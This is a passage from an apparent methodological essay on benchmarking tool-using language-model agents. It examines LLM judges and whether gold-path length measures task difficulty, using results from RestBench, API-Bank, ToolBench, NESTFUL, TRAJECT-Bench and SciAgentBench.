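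A judge is most useful for the parts of a run that a fixed check can't cover, and several recent benchmarks combine the two:

- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a reference in all 507 of its tasks. It adds other checks where the database isn't enough, and a run must pass every check.
- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its judge a list of conditions for success and the differences between the actual and expected data.
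- *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) keeps τ-bench's success rate and has GPT-5 check separately whether the agent followed the policy and described it truthfully.

A judge can also query the database directly. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge counts the new rows and looks up individual customers to check whether an agent copied 200 customer records correctly. The paper is about confirmation bias in such judges, so access to the data doesn't guarantee an independent verdict.

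For "Love Mariah", a program could check the user's playlists, and a judge could then read the reply to see whether the model described the new playlist correctly. A mistake by the judge would not affect the playlist check.

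## Path length as a measure of difficulty

Song and colleagues use the length of a gold path to measure how complex a request is. This is plausible because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. But requests with longer paths also tend to differ in other ways, such as the endpoints they need, and on some benchmarks models do better on the tasks that should take more calls.

### The case for it

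Suppose a language model makes each call correctly with probability p, regardless of how the other calls went, and one wrong call ruins the task. Its chance of completing a path of n calls is then p^n. For p = 0.9:

| Calls (n) | Chance of completing the path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 72.9% |
| 4 | 65.6% |

If errors on each call are independent, a language model that gets nine out of ten calls right would fail about a third of the requests that take four calls. Small improvements in per-call accuracy also matter more on long paths. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the success rate by 5 percentage points for requests that take one call and by almost 16 points for those that take four.

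These assumptions don't hold in real runs. If a model notices every failed call and can retry it once with the same 90% chance of success, each call succeeds 99% of the time and a four-call path succeeds 96.1% of the time. Retries help much less when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, such as when a model repeats a call with an invalid id.

Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model gets every call right on half of the tasks and 80% of calls right on the other half. It gets 90% of calls right overall, but it completes 70.5% of four-call paths, compared with 65.6% if the errors were spread evenly across tasks. In the extreme case, it gets every call right on 90% of tasks and every call wrong on the rest, so its success rate is 90% at every path length.

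The formula can also overestimate the completion rate, because p may fall as a run goes on and the model has more replies to keep track of. If the chances of success on four successive calls were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the model would complete 45.9% of the paths.

### RestBench's results by length

Song and colleagues compared success rates at each path length and found that every method did worse on longer paths. At length four, the other methods did poorly on both services, while RestGPT still satisfied over 40% of the requests. The table shows the number of tasks at each length and how much one task adds to the score.

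| Path length | TMDB tasks | Points per task | Spotify tasks | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.0 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 66 | 1.5 | 18 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 50.0 | 9 | 11.1 |

TMDB has only two tasks of length four, so a single run can score 0, 50 or 100% on them. RestGPT's score of "over 40%" means it satisfied at least one of the two requests. A method that scored 0% could have satisfied only one request fewer than RestGPT.

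Spotify has nine tasks of length four, so the lowest possible score above 40% is four out of nine (44%). RestGPT's overall result fits 40 successes in 55 tasks. If four of those successes were on the nine longest tasks, it completed 36 of the 46 shorter ones (78%), assuming that the two missing tasks were also short. If length made no difference, RestGPT would do this badly on the nine longest tasks only about 5% of the time. The drop on Spotify is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, because four successes out of nine are consistent with a true rate from 14% to 79%.

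All five methods did worse on long paths, but they all attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems that length makes a task harder. If the few long requests happened to need endpoints that are hard to use, every method would have trouble with them.

RestBench's overall scores allow another test of the formula. Spotify's gold paths are longer on average (2.6 calls against 2.3), so p^n predicts that every method will do worse on Spotify than on TMDB. The table shows the value of p that reproduces each method's TMDB score, and the score that this p predicts on Spotify's 57 tasks.

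| Method | p | Predicted Spotify success | Actual Spotify success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.57 | 27% | 14.5% |
| DEPS | 0.64 | 35% | 19.3% |
| ReAct | 0.69 | 41% | 54.5% |
| Reflexion | 0.74 | 49% | 59.6% |
| RestGPT | 0.88 | 72% | 72.7% |

The prediction for RestGPT is almost exact, perhaps by coincidence, but the other four are wrong by 11 to 16 points, two too high and two too low. ReAct and Reflexion even did better on Spotify than on TMDB. With so few tasks, some of this is probably chance, but the type of service seems to matter more than a small difference in average path length.

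### API-Bank: GPT-4 does well at planning

API-Bank's first level tests making calls, the second adds searching for the right API before each call, and the third adds planning several calls for a single request. The table shows the share of correct calls for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Lynx, a small model that Li and colleagues trained for the task.

| Level | Dialogues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
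| Call | 214 | 63.66% | 59.40% | 49.87% |
| Search and call | 50 | 37.04% | 38.52% | 30.37% |
| Plan, search and call | 50 | 70.00% | 22.00% | 20.00% |

GPT-3.5 and Lynx perform worse as the required ability increases, but GPT-4 got its best score at the planning level. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that every model's performance falls. They suggest that GPT-4 is particularly good at reasoning and planning.

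The planning scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each of the 50 dialogues received a single mark. In that case, GPT-4's true rate could be between 56% and 81%, so it may be no better at planning than at plain calls. GPT-3.5's fall of 37 points is too large to be due to chance. The same increase in path length therefore seems to have greatly reduced GPT-3.5's score but barely affected GPT-4's.

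GPT-4 did worst at the middle level, and failed searches caused 68% of its errors. Finding the right API was harder for GPT-4 than making several calls. While designing the benchmark, Li and colleagues also found that one call and several calls were similarly difficult when the model can see all the APIs, so they merged the separate levels they had planned.

### ToolBench: the pattern reverses

On ToolBench, GPT-4 with depth-first search passed 79.5% of the requests in one group that combined tools from the same category, but only 60.0% in the corresponding single-tool group, even though Qin and colleagues describe the multi-tool requests as harder.

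This comparison is weak evidence about path length, because the prompt for single-tool requests also required several calls. The groups differ in the number of tools per request, which doesn't determine the number of calls.

ToolBench's pass rules may also have favoured multi-tool requests, since a model can pass by giving up when no tool helps. When Guo and colleagues later filtered out unsolvable requests for StableToolBench, the share they removed was about twice as large for multi-tool requests as for single-tool ones. If ToolBench's original judge also classed more multi-tool requests as unsolvable, models could pass more of them by giving up.

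The table compares the original scores with those on StableToolBench's solvable requests. All three models used depth-first search, and each figure is an average over the groups of that type.

| Model | Benchmark | Single tool | Same category | Same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ToolBench | 66.2% | 78.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4 | StableToolBench | 58.5% | 54.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | ToolBench | 60.0% | 73.3% | 62.0% |
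| GPT-3.5 | StableToolBench | 64.5% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| ToolLLaMA | ToolBench | 60.0% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| ToolLLaMA | StableToolBench | 47.7% | 41.4% | 53.6% |

On StableToolBench, same-category requests went from the highest scores to the lowest for all three models, and all ten combinations of model and method that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on them than on single-tool requests. Requests that combine tools from the same collection also need several tools, yet every model that used the search got its best score on them.

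Guo and colleagues changed the requests, the judge and the server together, so the pass rules may not be the only reason for the reversal. The same-collection group also has only 61 solvable requests. Still, the number of tools is a poor measure of difficulty, because a good measure should not reverse when the scoring improves.

### Dependencies, depth and shape

Two tasks with the same path length can have very different structures. The table shows four tasks from RestBench and NESTFUL.

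| Task | Path length | Dependencies | Calls in the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the volume and skip a song | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Find the director of the most trending movie | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Create the "Love Mariah" playlist | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Find the radius of the circle on the poster | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Basu and colleagues took the four best models on NESTFUL, with three worked examples in the prompt, and compared their final-answer scores by the number of dependencies, the number of links in the longest run, and the shape of the task. The models got about 75% of the answers right when a task had a single dependency. Their scores fell sharply when there were two or more dependencies, or two or more links in the longest run.

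However, nearly all of NESTFUL's Python tasks have just one dependency, while the math tasks are longer and usually have more. Comparing tasks that have one dependency with tasks that have several therefore largely means comparing Python tasks with math tasks. A fairer test would use only the math tasks.

The way the calls were connected also seemed to matter. The models did fairly well when one call's output fed the next, but much worse when a call needed the outputs of two earlier calls. For example, to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, a model calls `square` twice and then subtracts. Both results come from the same function, so the model has to keep track of which is which, because swapping them gives −7 instead of 7.

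A task in which two calls feed a third differs in shape from a task in which one call feeds a second, but it also has more calls. To isolate the effect of shape, researchers could compare the first task with a chain of three calls. Both have three calls and two dependencies, but the chain has the longer run of dependent calls. If models still did worse when one call needed two outputs, neither path length nor depth could be the reason.

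### More APIs to choose from

A task can also get harder while its gold path stays the same. For example, when RestBench's experiment added irrelevant endpoints, every method except RestGPT did worse on the same requests. RestGPT's design may explain why it was hardly affected. Its planner describes the next step in plain words without reading the list of endpoints, so only the selector has to choose from the longer list.

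TRAJECT-Bench reports a similar effect with retrievers, programs that choose a short list of tools for the model. With one retriever, Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 90.6% of the explicit requests with independent calls when the retriever picked 20 tools from the request's own subject area, such as travel or music. The score fell to 85.2% when the retriever picked the 20 from all 1,228 tools.

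The retriever also found fewer of the necessary tools in the larger collection (87.7% against 94.5%), so distraction wasn't the only cause. A missing tool does more harm than an irrelevant one. When requests were worded indirectly, the retriever found only 57.8% of the necessary tools even within the right subject area, and Claude 4's exact-match score was 2.8%, compared with 44.5% when it could see all the tools in that area.

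### TRAJECT-Bench's results by length

TRAJECT-Bench covers longer paths than RestBench, with requests that need from three to more than ten tools. TRAJECT-Bench reports that exact match fell for every model as the number of tools increased, most steeply between three and five. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven tools.

These results are for requests with independent calls, so dependencies between calls can't explain the decline. The scoring explains part of it, because an exact match requires the model to choose every tool correctly, which is harder when there are more tools.

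He et al. conclude that the step from short to medium paths is the main bottleneck. But under p^n, the largest drop also comes early. If a model had a 95% chance of choosing each tool correctly, its exact match would fall by 8.4 points from three tools to five, and by 7.5 points from five to seven. A steep early drop could therefore occur even if medium paths posed no special difficulty. The collapse beyond seven tools is more informative, because a constant p can't produce it.

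TRAJECT-Bench also shows how much difficulty can vary when path length is fixed. Its explicit and indirect requests share the same gold paths and differ only in wording. The table compares exact match for these two versions and for the separate set of chained requests.

| Model | Explicit | Indirect | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 69.3% |
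| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 82.1% |

Indirect wording lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 66 points, even though the calls in the gold path stayed the same. Scores differed much less between chained requests and explicit requests with independent calls, though this comparison is less reliable because the chained requests are different tasks. Kimi K2 scored slightly higher on the chained requests.

### Longer runs

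*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer paths. Its benchmark, SciAgentBench, has 259 science tasks and 1,780 tools for jobs such as analysing molecules. The tasks are grouped by the number of steps in a reference path that experts checked. Of these tasks, 54 take up to three steps, 126 take four to seven, and 79 take eight or more.

| Model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
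|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 57.1% | 22.6% | 4.6% |
| Average of all models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

The three named models score almost equally on short tasks but are 30 points apart on long ones. Some tasks may be missing from the scores, since Qwen's 4.6% matches three successes out of 65 tasks rather than 79. But even if Qwen had solved the other 14, it would have scored only 21.5%.

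GPT-5's score fell less on long tasks than p^n predicts, where p is the chance of completing each step and n is the number of steps. With a constant p, its 58.8% on short tasks would drop to at most 24.3% on long ones, even if every short task took three steps and every long task only eight. It scored 34.6% on long tasks, though there are few enough tasks that the difference could be due to chance.

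Some of the gap between models probably comes from how well they recover from errors. Shen and colleagues measured how often a model took a correct action immediately after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate was 40% at steps two and three, 57% at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% at steps ten to twelve. These swings may partly reflect small numbers of errors at each stage. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, a weaker model, fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. A formula that assumes every retry is equally likely to succeed would fit neither model.

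SciAgentBench doesn't isolate the effect of length, because its long tasks differ from its short ones in other ways. The average problem text is about twice as long for tasks with eight or more steps as for those with up to three. A model also succeeds at a task only if it answers every sub-question, and long tasks may have more of them. However, the researchers discarded tasks on which four leading models averaged over 50%, so the remaining short tasks are unusually hard for their length. This could make the decline look smaller than in an ordinary set of tasks.

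The reference path can also be longer than the task requires. SciAgentBench's reference paths must average at least 4.6 steps, but GPT-5 made only 3.4 tool calls per task and solved 32.3% of the tasks without any tools. When a model can solve a task by itself, the reference path is just one solution, and its length is a poor guide to how many calls the model needs.

Researchers can test the effect of path length by giving a model the same tasks with and without a tool for writing programs. One program can make many calls, so the model issues fewer itself. Suppose a model issues 60 calls per task without the tool and succeeds on 55% of the tasks. If its failures came only from a constant risk per call, the chance p that a call succeeds would be about 0.99, and cutting the number of calls to 16 would raise success on the tasks to about 85%. A much smaller gain would suggest that most failures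 had other causes, such as misunderstanding the request. The comparison doesn't test length alone, however, because writing a program is a different skill from making calls one at a time.

A cleaner test would vary the number of calls but keep the kind of work the same. For example, researchers could ask for playlists of one, two, four or eight named songs, each of which the model has to search for separately. The longer requests would need the same endpoints and type of reasoning, so a success rate below p^n would be evidence that long runs make each call less reliable.

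### What path length can be used for

Path length helps describe what a benchmark covers. RestBench's gold paths have at most four calls, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle a sequence of 20 calls. Path length also gives a rough idea of what a run will cost and a baseline for counting extra calls.

Path length can also help to compare models, provided that they attempt the same tasks and there are enough tasks of each length. SciAgentBench's results by length show a large difference between GPT-5 and Qwen that would not have been visible from the short tasks alone. A benchmark needs roughly 100 tasks of each length to measure a success rate near 50% to within about 10 points, and none of RestBench's groups is that large.

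Path length is much less useful for comparing the difficulty of individual requests, especially across services. When Spotify changed its endpoints for apps in Development Mode, the gold path for "Love Mariah" went from four calls to three, although the user wanted the same playlist. If each call has a 90% chance of success, this change alone would raise the chance of completing the request, p^n, from 65.6% to 72.9%. But a vaguer request or a longer list of endpoints could easily cancel that gain.

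Benchmark makers should therefore report path length together with the number of dependencies, the longest run of dependent calls, and the number of endpoints available to the model. They should also state whether the request includes the inputs or the model must find them. Researchers could then compare tasks that differ in length but are otherwise similar.
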